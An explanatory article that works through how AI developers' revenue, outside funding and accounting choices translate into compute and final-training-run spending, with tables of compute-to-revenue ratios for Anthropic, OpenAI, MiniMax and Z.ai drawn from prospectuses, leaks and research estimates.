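# How AI company revenue relates to spending on training compute: reinvestment shares and valuation multiples

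## What connects an AI company's revenue to its training budget?

Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, build AI models and sell access to them. They build a model by training it, which means running a huge number of calculations on specialised chips in data centers. This computing power is called compute, a term that also covers the chips and data centers themselves. Compute is expensive, and customers pay for part of it, so many forecasters of AI progress use the companies' revenue to estimate their future spending on training.

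They care about that spending because more compute has generally meant better models. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the industry, credits growth in compute with much of the progress so far. The institute's economic model, *GATE* (2025), treats "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, as the key input to what AI can do. This simplification leaves out the supply and quality of training data. Because chips improve, even a flat training budget buys more compute over time. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) used a rate of improvement that works out at about 38% more compute per dollar each year.

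Revenue is useful for estimating training budgets mostly because outsiders can see it. AI companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute, as Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai revealed their development spending only when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Anthropic published its accounts in its October 2026 share sale prospectus but did not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The press reports revenue figures far more often. Revenue also attracts investors, and in *An update on AI’s most important number*, You and Bye (2026) describe a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, revenue brings in compute, and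 compute makes better AI.

### From revenue to a training run

The usual calculation is a chain of four terms:

**spending on final training runs = revenue × compute-to-revenue ratio × development share of compute × final-run share of development compute**

Compute spending is a company's cost of computing in a given period, whether it rents the chips, leases them, or owns them and writes off their cost over several years. The compute-to-revenue ratio is compute spending divided by revenue for the same period. Serving compute, also called inference, is used to answer customers' requests. The rest is development compute (R&D compute in company accounts), which covers experiments, the generation of training data, models that the company never releases, and final training runs. A final training run produces a released model and includes post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into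 a usable product.

A hypothetical company with revenue of $10 billion a year and a compute-to-revenue ratio of 0.8 spends $8 billion a year on compute. If 60% of that goes to development, the development budget is $4.8 billion. If final training runs take 15% of development compute, the company spends $720 million on them, or about 7% of revenue.

Because the terms multiply, an error in any one of them changes the answer by the same proportion. If the true compute-to-revenue ratio is 1.0 rather than 0.8, final runs cost $900 million. If the development share is 50% rather than 60%, they cost $600 million. Errors in the same direction compound. If all four true values are 20% above the estimates, the answer is $1.49 billion, about five times the $295 million it would be if all four were 20% below. Independent errors partly cancel, so the result is then typically off by about 40%.

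An error of a given size matters most in the final-run share, because it is the smallest term. Raising that share by five percentage points, from 15% to 20%, increases the result by a third, while raising the development share from 60% to 65% increases it by only 8%. Denain and Wu's estimates of the final-run share for OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax range from 9.6% to 22.6%, which would put the invented company's final-run spending between $460 million and $1.08 billion. Cottier and colleagues had earlier assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, which implies a share between 25% and 83%. The estimates probably differ partly because Denain and Wu divide by everything a company spends on development compute, while Cottier and colleagues were costing individual models.

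The chain is true by definition when written out in full. The first ratio is compute spending over revenue, the second is development compute over compute spending, and so on, so everything cancels except the cost of the final runs. The chain becomes a forecast only when someone uses a ratio from another year or another company, and the ratios change. Anthropic's compute-to-revenue ratio fell from 2.5 to about 0.5 between early 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, according to figures in Tom's Hardware. A new model also doesn't always need a bigger final run than the last one. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

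### Where the rest of the money comes from

Nothing in the chain requires a company to live on its revenue. A second identity keeps track of that, and it holds for any company over any period:

**revenue + new equity + debt + cash from a parent company = compute + staff + other costs + cash kept**

New equity is money from selling new shares. A laboratory with a parent company can draw on the parent's earnings, as Google DeepMind can with Alphabet's. Cash kept is the amount the company adds to its savings, and is negative when the company spends from them.

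Suppose the invented company sells $9 billion of new shares and borrows $3 billion. With its $10 billion of revenue it now has $22 billion. It spends $15 billion on compute, $3 billion on staff and $2 billion on everything else, and keeps $2 billion. Its compute-to-revenue ratio is 1.5, and with the other shares as before its final runs cost $1.35 billion. Rearranging the identity shows what allows this:

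**compute-to-revenue ratio = 1 + (outside money − staff − other costs − cash kept) ÷ revenue**

A company spends more than 100% of its revenue on compute whenever outside money exceeds the three items subtracted from it. The excess can be very large in young companies. According to Epoch AI's breakdown of Z.ai's accounts, the company spent about $192 million on compute in the first half of 2025, against revenue of $27 million.

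How much a company can raise by selling shares depends on its valuation, the price investors put on the whole company. If they value the invented company at $200 billion, including the new money, its valuation multiple is 20, because $200 billion is 20 times its past year's revenue. Some writers divide by run-rate or expected revenue instead, which gives a lower multiple for a growing company. The $9 billion of new shares gives the new investors 4.5% of the company, a percentage called the dilution. Some forecasts account for this outside money with a single multiplier on revenue, called a valuation factor.

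A company can raise money without spending it right away. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, so nearly all of it counted as "cash kept" for the time being. Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, note that this cash earned more than $1 billion in interest in half a year. The identity has no separate term for this source of money.

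A reported loss is an equally poor guide to how much cash a company has used. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* attributes $72.4 billion of it to notes that investors can swap for shares. The notes gained value as the company did, and accounting rules require Anthropic to record that gain as a loss. Mowshowitz puts the company's cash flow over the same six months at a positive $3.9 billion.

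Paying staff in shares is a smaller source of confusion. It counts as an expense even though no cash changes hands, so keeping the identity in balance means entering it on both sides, as new equity and as staff costs. The amounts can be large. For four well-known models, Cottier and colleagues estimated that research staff costs, including shares, made up 29% to 49% of total development costs.

### Which year's revenue?

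Newspapers usually report an AI company's run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rather than what it earned over a calendar year. An unusually good four weeks can therefore inflate the figure. OpenAI multiplies four weeks of revenue by 13, according to The Information's *The Math Behind Anthropic’s Mad Revenue Growth*. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription revenue, according to a Reuters Breakingviews account quoted by Willison (2026).

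A slow-growing company's revenue for a year is close to its run rate at the end of that year. If the run rate grows by a factor of *g* over the year, at a steady percentage rate, revenue for the year is the final run rate times (1 − 1/*g*) ÷ ln *g*. That is 61% of the final run rate if it triples and 40% if it grows ninefold. Anthropic's run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion in 2025, according to You and Bye, while its revenue for the year was $4.6 billion, or 51% of the final run rate.

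By mid-2026 the spread was wider still. Anthropic's revenue over the twelve months to June was just under $20 billion, its second-quarter revenue multiplied by four was about $46 billion, and its reported run rate at the end of July was $65 billion. Applying a compute-to-revenue ratio from full-year accounts to a run rate will therefore overestimate compute spending. If the invented company's $10 billion is a run rate that has just tripled, its revenue for the year was $6.1 billion, and the estimate for final runs falls from $720 million to about $440 million.

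Accounting differences also distort comparisons between companies. When customers buy through a cloud provider, OpenAI books only its own share of the sale, while Anthropic books the full price, as You and Bye explain. This makes Anthropic's revenue look larger for the same business and its compute-to-revenue ratio look lower.

### Buying, renting and writing off

AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, as Epoch AI's *Our latest work* notes. Suppose one costs $40,000 together with its share of the server and the network, and lasts five years. Its owner can count the whole price when buying it, as capital expenditure, or write the price off in equal parts over the chip's life. A company that rents the same chip pays by the hour. At $2 an hour, close to the going rate that Epoch AI used to estimate OpenAI's costs in 2024, the three records look like this:

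| Record | Year 1 | Year 2 | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Write-off in equal parts | $8,000 | $8,000 | $40,000 |
| Rental at $2 an hour | $17,520 | $17,520 | $87,600 |

The rental price is higher partly because it also covers electricity, the building and the owner's profit. But one chip can add $40,000, $17,520 or $8,000 to "spending on compute" in the first year, depending on how it is counted, so ratios that use different figures cannot be compared.

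Cottier and colleagues compared two of these methods across the largest training runs from 2016 to 2023. In the method they preferred, they added the cost of energy to the value the chips lost during training, assuming that hardware loses about 28% of its value each year as better chips appear. In the other, they multiplied the hours of chip time by the rental price. Estimated costs grew at similar rates under both methods, 2.4 times a year under the first and 2.5 times under the second, but the rental figures were about twice as high on average. They thought the rental figures were too high because the biggest developers owned their chips or had private deals. This objection is weaker for companies that rent, since a rental price is closer to what they pay. MiniMax uses only cloud services for development, and OpenAI owned almost no compute in 2024.

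Company accounts have the same problem, though it is harder to see. Epoch AI based its estimate for OpenAI on reports of $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute in 2024, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed two years, which put the full research cost at $2 billion and total development spending at $5 billion. A guess of three years would have raised the total to $6 billion. Z.ai's disclosed figure covers fees to outside compute suppliers but omits the hardware that Z.ai owns.

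A compute commitment is a contract to buy or lease computing in later years, and it becomes an expense only as the capacity arrives. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*, Anthropic had $895.4 billion in contractual obligations in its amended prospectus of November 2026. Its compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of that year was $8.95 billion, about 1% of that amount.

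### The run and the cluster

A final training run occupies a cluster, a large group of linked chips, for a few months, after which the chips go on to other work. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's final run cost $40 million in hardware depreciation and energy. The hardware cost about $800 million to buy. Either figure could be called the cost of training GPT-4, though the second is twenty times the first.

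GPT-4.5 is a larger example. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI rented between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low ends of these ranges gives a training cost of about $130 million, and multiplying the high ends gives about $1.2 billion. At $40,000 per chip, the price used in the earlier example, buying the cluster would have cost $1.6 billion to $4 billion.

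People who discuss training costs publicly often don't specify which cost they mean. In 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said developers would soon spend close to a billion dollars on a single training run, and Cottier and colleagues had to infer that he meant the written-off cost.

The last term of the chain should use the cost of the training run, because charging the whole cluster to one model would mean counting the same chips again for the next. But someone has to pay for the cluster before the run can happen. A typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front and then $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so nearly all the money is needed before training starts. If the AI company leases the site, the landlord or the landlord's lenders provide that money, and the company's compute spending includes only the rent.

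## What share of revenue do AI companies spend on compute?

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute for every dollar of revenue, down from more than ten dollars in 2023. OpenAI will probably spend $1.40 to $1.50 per dollar of revenue in 2026, and MiniMax and Z.ai spent several times their revenue on compute in 2025. This ratio varies so much that a forecaster who applies one company's or year's ratio to another needs to know why it was high or low.

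| Company | Period | Revenue | Compute spending | Ratio | Status of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023 | $41 million | $433 million | 10.6 | Prospectus |
| Anthropic | 2024 | about $380 million | about $2.4 billion | about 6 | Worked out from reported growth |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.33 billion | 1.6 | Prospectus |
| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.33 billion | 2.0 | Prospectus |
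| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $8.95 billion | 0.55 | Prospectus |
| Anthropic | Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion | $5.56 billion | 0.48 | Prospectus |
| Anthropic | Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | 0.58 | Amended prospectus, unaudited |
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $3.5 billion | about $7 billion | about 2 | Estimates |
| OpenAI | 2025 | $13.1 billion | about $17 billion | about 1.3 | Revenue leaked, compute estimated |
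| OpenAI | 2026 | $33–36 billion | about $50 billion | 1.4–1.5 | Revenue estimated, compute from testimony |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $53 million | $180 million | 3.4 | Prospectus |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | $27 million | $192 million | 7.1 | Prospectus |

### Where the figures come from

Anthropic's rows are the most reliable. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, contains accounts up to June 2026, and an amendment a week later added the third quarter, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The third-quarter compute bill comes from Sacra, a firm that researches private companies.

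The 2024 row is less exact. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, based on a copy of the prospectus that the agency saw in September, reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute in 2025, three times the 2024 amount, and had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, twelve times the 2024 amount. These multiples imply about $2.4 billion of compute spending and $380 million of revenue in 2024. Reuters rounded both multiples, so the true ratio of compute spending to revenue could be anywhere from 5 to 8. A leak gives some support to the compute figure. According to Where's Your Ed At's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*, Anthropic paid Amazon's cloud business $1.35 billion in 2024 and $2.66 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The 2024 payments equal 55% of the $2.4 billion estimate, which is similar to the 61% share for the first nine months of 2025, calculated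 from the compute spending that Anthropic later filed.

OpenAI has filed its prospectus only confidentially, so every OpenAI ratio contains at least one estimate. Epoch AI's figure of about $7 billion for OpenAI's 2024 compute spending combines the $5 billion of development spending described earlier with about $2 billion for serving customers. In the run rates that You and Bye collected, OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from about $2 billion to about $5.5 billion during 2024. Steady growth between those points would have produced about $3.5 billion in revenue for the year.

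Leaked audited accounts show that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and total costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Epoch AI reports that Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes this as roughly triple the 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion for 2025. Close to half of OpenAI's 2025 costs went to Microsoft, its main cloud supplier at the time, which is consistent with that estimate. But OpenAI also rented from other suppliers, and its payments to Microsoft may have covered more than compute.

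OpenAI's 2026 ratio is based on planned spending and estimated revenue. The company's run rate was about $21 billion in January and just over $40 billion in August, according to You and Bye. Revenue for 2026 would be about $33 billion if the run rate stayed at $40 billion for the rest of the year, or about $36 billion if it kept growing at the same pace.

Epoch AI took the MiniMax and Z.ai figures from the companies' Hong Kong prospectuses. Z.ai's ratio is a minimum because its compute figure leaves out the hardware the company owns.

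### Reading the right line of the accounts

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion and operating expenses of about $34.5 billion, of which compute made up $18.8 billion. News coverage often gives the company's net loss, which was $104 billion over the same period, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Adding that loss to revenue would overstate the company's spending, at $137 billion.

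Most of the difference comes from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can swap for shares. Suppose an investor lends $1 billion to a company worth $100 billion, on a note that converts into 1% of its shares. If the company's value rises to $500 billion, the note is worth $5 billion, and the company records a $4 billion loss even though it hasn't paid anyone. When the investor takes the shares, the debt disappears and the company stops recording the yearly charge.

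Anthropic has recorded a charge of this kind every year as its valuation rose. The charge was $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025, according to Hindustan Times, and about $94.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer. In each of these periods it exceeded Anthropic's total compute spending. The net loss can therefore be misleading. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had its lowest compute-to-revenue ratio so far and an operating profit of $974 million, but it reported a net loss of $66.3 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

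The operating result is a better guide because it leaves out the revaluation of the notes, but it still includes non-cash costs. Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter included $2 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Over the first nine months of 2026, its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, according to Sacra.

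Cash figures can also give a distorted picture of compute spending, because companies sometimes pay for capacity long before they use it. Where's Your Ed At quotes a report that Anthropic used up $5.6 billion of cash in 2024, more than half of it in a one-off payment for data center access. That payment would have exceeded the roughly $2.4 billion of compute spending that Anthropic recorded for the year.

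The "compute and infrastructure" line is the one to use for Anthropic's compute spending, because it is a total across all the company's activities. Familiar headings such as "cost of revenue" each include only part of that total. In the first half of 2026, cost of revenue was $2.38 billion, while total compute spending was $8.95 billion, because Anthropic also records compute under research and under sales and marketing.

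### How accurate were the leaks?

Before Anthropic filed, outsiders relied on figures it had shown to investors. In December 2025, The Information reported that the company expected revenue of $4.5 billion for the year and had spent $4.1 billion on training. It also reported a gross margin of 40%, which is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI counted the other 60%, or $2.7 billion, as spending on compute to serve customers, which brought its estimate of total compute spending to $6.8 billion.

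| Anthropic, 2025 | From the leak | Later filed | Leak too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $4.6 billion | 2% |
| Compute spending | $6.8 billion | $7.33 billion | 7% |
| Total operating expenses | $9.7 billion | $12.65 billion | 23% |
| Compute-to-revenue ratio | 1.51 | 1.59 | 5% |

The leak gave a good estimate of the compute-to-revenue ratio but a poor one of total costs. Epoch AI had calculated total costs by adding the expected loss to revenue, but that loss was measured as EBITDA, which excludes interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. Companies often exclude employees' share awards from this measure too. These omissions probably explain much of the $2.95 billion gap in total costs, since the error in compute accounts for only about $0.5 billion.

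Leaks of quarterly revenue were even closer to the filed figures. Fortune (2026) carried a Bloomberg report, based on documents for prospective investors, that put Anthropic's second-quarter revenue at more than $11.5 billion. Anthropic later filed $11.56 billion. For the third quarter, Mowshowitz gave Bloomberg's figure of $16.8 billion, and the filed figure was $16.96 billion. If leaks about OpenAI are as accurate, its 2025 revenue is the most reliable number in its three rows, and most of the uncertainty in its ratio comes from compute spending.

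### Compute as a share of total costs

Epoch AI calculated from the leaked Anthropic figures and the two Chinese prospectuses that compute made up between 57% and 70% of each company's total costs. Anthropic had the highest share, at 70%, but it falls to 58% using the costs the company later filed. The next table includes that correction and adds newer figures.

| Company and period | Compute | Staff | Other costs | Total costs ÷ revenue |
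|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | 57% | 15% | 27% | 5.9 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 62% | 23% | 15% | 11.6 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 50% | not known | not known | 2.6 |
| Anthropic, 2025, leaked | 70% | 30% with other costs | – | 2.2 |
| Anthropic, 2025, filed | 58% | 42% with other costs | – | 2.75 |
| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | 55% | 45% with other costs | – | 1.04 |

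Leaving out the superseded leak, compute's share of costs lies between about 50% and 62% in every row, while total costs range from about 1 to nearly 12 times revenue. The compute-to-revenue ratio is the product of the two:

**compute-to-revenue ratio = compute's share of costs × (total costs ÷ revenue)**

A company's ratio of compute spending to revenue is compute's share of its costs multiplied by the ratio of its costs to its revenue. For Z.ai that is 0.62 × 11.6, or about 7.1, and for Anthropic in 2026 it is 0.55 × 1.04, or about 0.57. The companies differ mainly in how far their total spending exceeds their revenue, and much less in how they divide that spending. When a company breaks even, its costs equal its revenue, so its ratio equals compute's share of its costs. If that share stays where it has been, it would spend about 50% to 60% of its revenue on compute. Four companies over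 two years are thin evidence for a rule, but Anthropic was close to breaking even in mid-2026 and its ratio was in or near that range.

Companies with similar revenue can spend very different multiples of it on compute. Anthropic in 2023, MiniMax in 2025 and Z.ai in 2025 each earned roughly $40 million to $70 million a year, but they spent 10.6, 3.4 and 7.1 times their revenue on compute, respectively. At that size, a company's compute budget depends almost entirely on how much money its investors have given it.

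### Why Anthropic's ratio fell

Between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic's compute spending grew 17-fold and its revenue about 112-fold. Much of the early fall in the ratio of compute spending to revenue therefore reflects how little the company earned at first. It had to develop models before it could sell them, and $433 million of compute would have been very large relative to almost any young company's sales.

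The later fall is more informative. Combining the filed totals with quarterly figures from the press gives this series:

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute spending | Ratio | Revenue per compute dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38 billion | $0.94 billion | 2.51 | $0.40 |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79 billion | $1.39 billion | 1.76 | $0.57 |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | $2.05 billion | 1.48 | $0.67 |
| Q4 2025 | $2.05 billion | $2.95 billion | 1.44 | $0.70 |
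| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | $3.39 billion | 0.72 | $1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | $5.56 billion | 0.48 | $2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | 0.58 | $1.72 |

The last column is the inverse of the compute-to-revenue ratio. The prospectus emphasises its rise from $0.40 to $2.08, most of which happened in the first half of 2026. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, revenue grew 5.6-fold while compute spending less than doubled. You and Bye link the jump in revenue to coding agents, AI systems that do programming work on their own, which became much more useful around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

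Compute spending couldn't follow revenue that quickly, because Anthropic orders most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. The company said its compute base "did not fluctuate with in-period demand", Tom's Hardware reports. Much of the capacity it used in the second quarter of 2026 came from decisions it had made by the second quarter of 2025, when its revenue was $787 million. The $5.56 billion compute bill was seven times that earlier revenue, but revenue grew almost 15-fold over the year, so the bill came to 48% of revenue. If revenue had grown fivefold, the same bill would have been 141% of revenue. Hindustan Times quotes Amodei's warning about this risk, that a company expecting tenfold annual growth could go bankrupt if it got fivefold growth instead.

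The lag explains why spending stayed low, but Anthropic also had to serve far more business with the capacity it had. Dwarkesh's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* describes three ways a developer can earn ten times as much while its computing capacity only triples. It can keep more of each sale after serving costs, it can devote more of its compute to customers, or the price of compute can rise along with the price of what it produces. The share of Anthropic's compute devoted to customers fell between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, which rules out the second. A higher price for compute would have raised Anthropic's spending as well as its revenue, so it can't explain a falling ratio of spending to revenue.

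In the first half of 2025, the cost of serving customers took up 88% of Anthropic's revenue, leaving a margin of 12%. A year later it took up 15%, leaving a margin of 85%, by Tom's Hardware's calculation. This change accounts for about half of the drop in the compute-to-revenue ratio between the two periods. The other half came from slower growth in spending on compute for all other purposes, which rose about fivefold while revenue rose 14-fold.

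Anthropic credits better models and more efficient operation, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. Scarcity also helped. Anthropic states in its prospectus that demand consistently exceeded what its available compute could supply, and Tom's Hardware infers that this shortage held serving costs down. With more chips to rent at ordinary prices, the company would presumably have spent more on compute and sold more as well. The 0.48 share was therefore lower than Anthropic would have chosen, and a forecaster who treats it as the company's preferred rate of spending is mistaken.

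### The rise in the third quarter of 2026

Anthropic obtained more compute that summer, and its compute bill rose by 78% from the second quarter to the third. Revenue rose by 47%, so the ratio of compute spending to revenue went from 0.48 to 0.58. The amended prospectus attributes the third-quarter operating loss mainly to the donation charges and to $5 billion of short-term compute, which costs "significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts.

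Short-term capacity made up just over half of the quarter's compute bill. The rest came to $4.86 billion, less than the previous quarter's total bill, so Anthropic had probably been renting some capacity at short notice before July.

The filing doesn't quantify "significantly more", but a modest premium would be enough to explain the rise. If short-term capacity cost 50% more than the same capacity under long contracts, all the compute Anthropic used would have cost about $8.2 billion at long-contract prices, and the ratio would have stayed at 0.48. If short-term capacity cost twice as much, the ratio at long-contract prices would have fallen to 0.43.

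Market prices suggest that a premium of this size is plausible. Dwarkesh reports that spot prices, the rates for renting chips immediately, have risen more than 40% from their low in February 2026. He also calculates that Google pays SpaceX about twice the spot price for a large block of chips, because a big developer needs security and scale that the spot market can't offer. Neither comparison involves Anthropic's own long contracts, so the true premium is unknown.

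Part of the extra money went on higher prices, so the rise in the ratio doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic used much more computing power for each dollar it earned. This matters for estimating training runs, because $1 billion spent at short notice buys fewer calculations than $1 billion spent under a contract from the year before.

Short-term capacity may add more to Anthropic's compute costs in the following quarters. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the chips in their deal are available, which Tom's Hardware expects in December 2026. That is about $9.3 billion a quarter, almost as much as Anthropic's compute bill for July to September. However, Anthropic can cancel with 90 days' notice from early 2027.

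### Why OpenAI's ratio fell less

Epoch AI estimates that compute spending grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Their revenue growth differs much more. After each company first reached a $1 billion run rate, revenue grew about tenfold a year at Anthropic and 3.4-fold at OpenAI, according to a separate Epoch AI comparison from before mid-2026.

Dividing compute growth by revenue growth gives the yearly change in the ratio. At Anthropic, the ratio shrinks to 40% of its previous level each year (4 ÷ 10). From 10.6 in 2023, it would fall to about 0.6 by the third quarter of 2026, close to the actual figure of 0.58. At OpenAI, the ratio declines by only 12% a year (3 ÷ 3.4). From about 2 in 2024, it would fall to about 1.5 in 2026, close to the estimate in the first table.

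OpenAI has thus expanded its compute almost as fast as its revenue. Its disclosures of electric power, which don't rely on financial accounts, are consistent with this. The capacity of its data centers rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, roughly tripling each year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew faster than its electric power, quadrupling each year, because newer chips do more with the same electricity.

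Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about what OpenAI will probably earn in the whole year. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute in those nine months, less than 40% of the $50 billion OpenAI plans to spend.

Accounting explains a little of this, because Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, counts the full price of sales through cloud companies as revenue. In the first half of 2026, those sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue, and fees to its partners were about $2.7 billion higher than a year earlier. If Anthropic subtracted that $2.7 billion from its revenue, its ratio for the half-year would rise from 0.55 to about 0.66.

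OpenAI's accounts also leave out some of the compute that runs its models. Microsoft runs these models on its own chips and sells access to them. OpenAI historically received only 20% of the revenue from those products, and since April 2026 it has received none, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Including this business would increase both OpenAI's revenue and its compute spending, so the effect on the ratio between them is uncertain. Even after the adjustment for partners' fees, OpenAI spends more than twice as much on compute per dollar of revenue as Anthropic.

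Anthropic's ratio of compute spending to revenue can't keep falling at its past rate for long. Another year of the same trend would take it from 0.58 to 0.23. Observer reports that the company has $70.7 billion of contract payments due in the year to September 2027, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. If its compute spending matches those payments, keeping the ratio at 0.58 would require about $122 billion in revenue, three and a half times Anthropic's revenue in the previous twelve months.

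## How much of the compute budget goes to training?

OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in early 2026 both spent most of their compute budgets on developing models, but final training runs are probably a small part of development. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute, of which about $2 billion went to serving customers and $5 billion to development. Only about $500 million of the development money went to the final training runs of models it released.

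### OpenAI in 2024

Epoch AI took the spending totals from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. According to these reports, serving customers cost $1.8 billion. The $5 billion figure for development depends on Epoch AI's guess that OpenAI was spreading its research costs over two years. Development is 74% of the combined $6.8 billion.

Epoch AI had to estimate the cost of the final runs itself. It counted models that OpenAI released or announced between about April 2024 and March 2025, since a company pays for training some months before a release. It estimated the number of chips used for GPT-4.5, the most expensive of these models, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona. The geometric midpoints of its ranges are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and a rental price of $2.12 per chip per hour, for a total of about $390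 million. GPT-4.5 therefore probably accounts for most of the roughly $480 million that Epoch AI estimates for all the final runs.

For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the number of calculations in each training run and converted it to dollars. Some estimates are very rough. The high estimate for Sora Turbo, a video generator, is 100 times the low one. For reasoning models such as o1, which OpenAI built by training existing models further, Epoch AI assumed that the extra training took between 1% and 30% of the compute used for the original model.

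The final training runs come to 9.6% of development compute, but this share depends on a guess about how many years OpenAI spread its research costs over. If it spread them over four years, development cost $7 billion and the share was about 7%. If it didn't spread them, development cost $4 billion and the share was 12%. The investor documents also gave forecast rather than actual spending for the last quarter of 2024.

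The estimate counts trial runs, which test a design before a big run, as development rather than as part of the final run. Someone who wants to know what it cost to create GPT-4.5 would probably include them and get a higher figure.

Epoch AI also leaves out the compute that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models in Microsoft products. Epoch AI thinks this could equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own compute. Adding that much, about $1.7 billion, to serving would lower the development share of the 2024 total from 74% to 59%.

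OpenAI's development share may have fallen in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) projected that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on development compute that year, which is 55% of its $16.3 billion cloud bill for the year. That projection dates from before the end of the year, so the true share could be quite different.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

Denain and Wu used the two Chinese prospectuses to check whether OpenAI's low final-run share was unusual. MiniMax spent $141 million on development compute between October 2024 and September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million between July 2024 and June 2025. Denain and Wu compared each sum with the cost of final runs for models released in a twelve-month window shifted one quarter later.

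Neither company published the cost of its final runs, so Denain and Wu worked it out from the number of operations (single calculations) in each run:

**cost of a run = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour**

The part before the price gives the number of chip-hours. Peak operations per second is the chip's theoretical maximum speed, which is 989 trillion for the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips. Denain and Wu used 1,513 trillion for MiniMax-M2, the only model whose developer reported using a faster, less precise number format. Utilization is the fraction of the peak that the chips achieve in practice, and 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

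Denain and Wu assumed $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and a utilization of 15% to 35% for most kinds of training. They assumed a lower utilization for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. The range for this stage is 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix.

These assumptions matter a lot. Take a run of 10²⁵ operations, which is the low end of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o:

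| Utilization | Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | $1.50 | 8.0 million | $12 million |
| 25% | $2.00 | 11.2 million | $22 million |
| 15% | $3.00 | 18.7 million | $56 million |
| 5% (reinforcement learning) | $2.00 | 56.2 million | $112 million |

To account for this uncertainty, Denain and Wu ran a simulation with 50,000 draws. Each draw used a random utilization and price, each with an 80% chance of falling inside its range, to calculate the total cost of a company's final runs. The simulation also varied the number of operations where a company hadn't published enough to determine it. Each draw applied the same utilization and price to every model because Denain and Wu assumed that these depend mostly on the market and the period. An error in either therefore shifts every model's estimated cost in the same direction and doesn't cancel out.

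| Company | Development compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

Final training runs make up less than half of development compute in all three cases, even though OpenAI's development budget was more than 20 times as large as either of the others. The exact shares are much less certain. Z.ai's share is probably too high because its development figure leaves out the hardware it owns.

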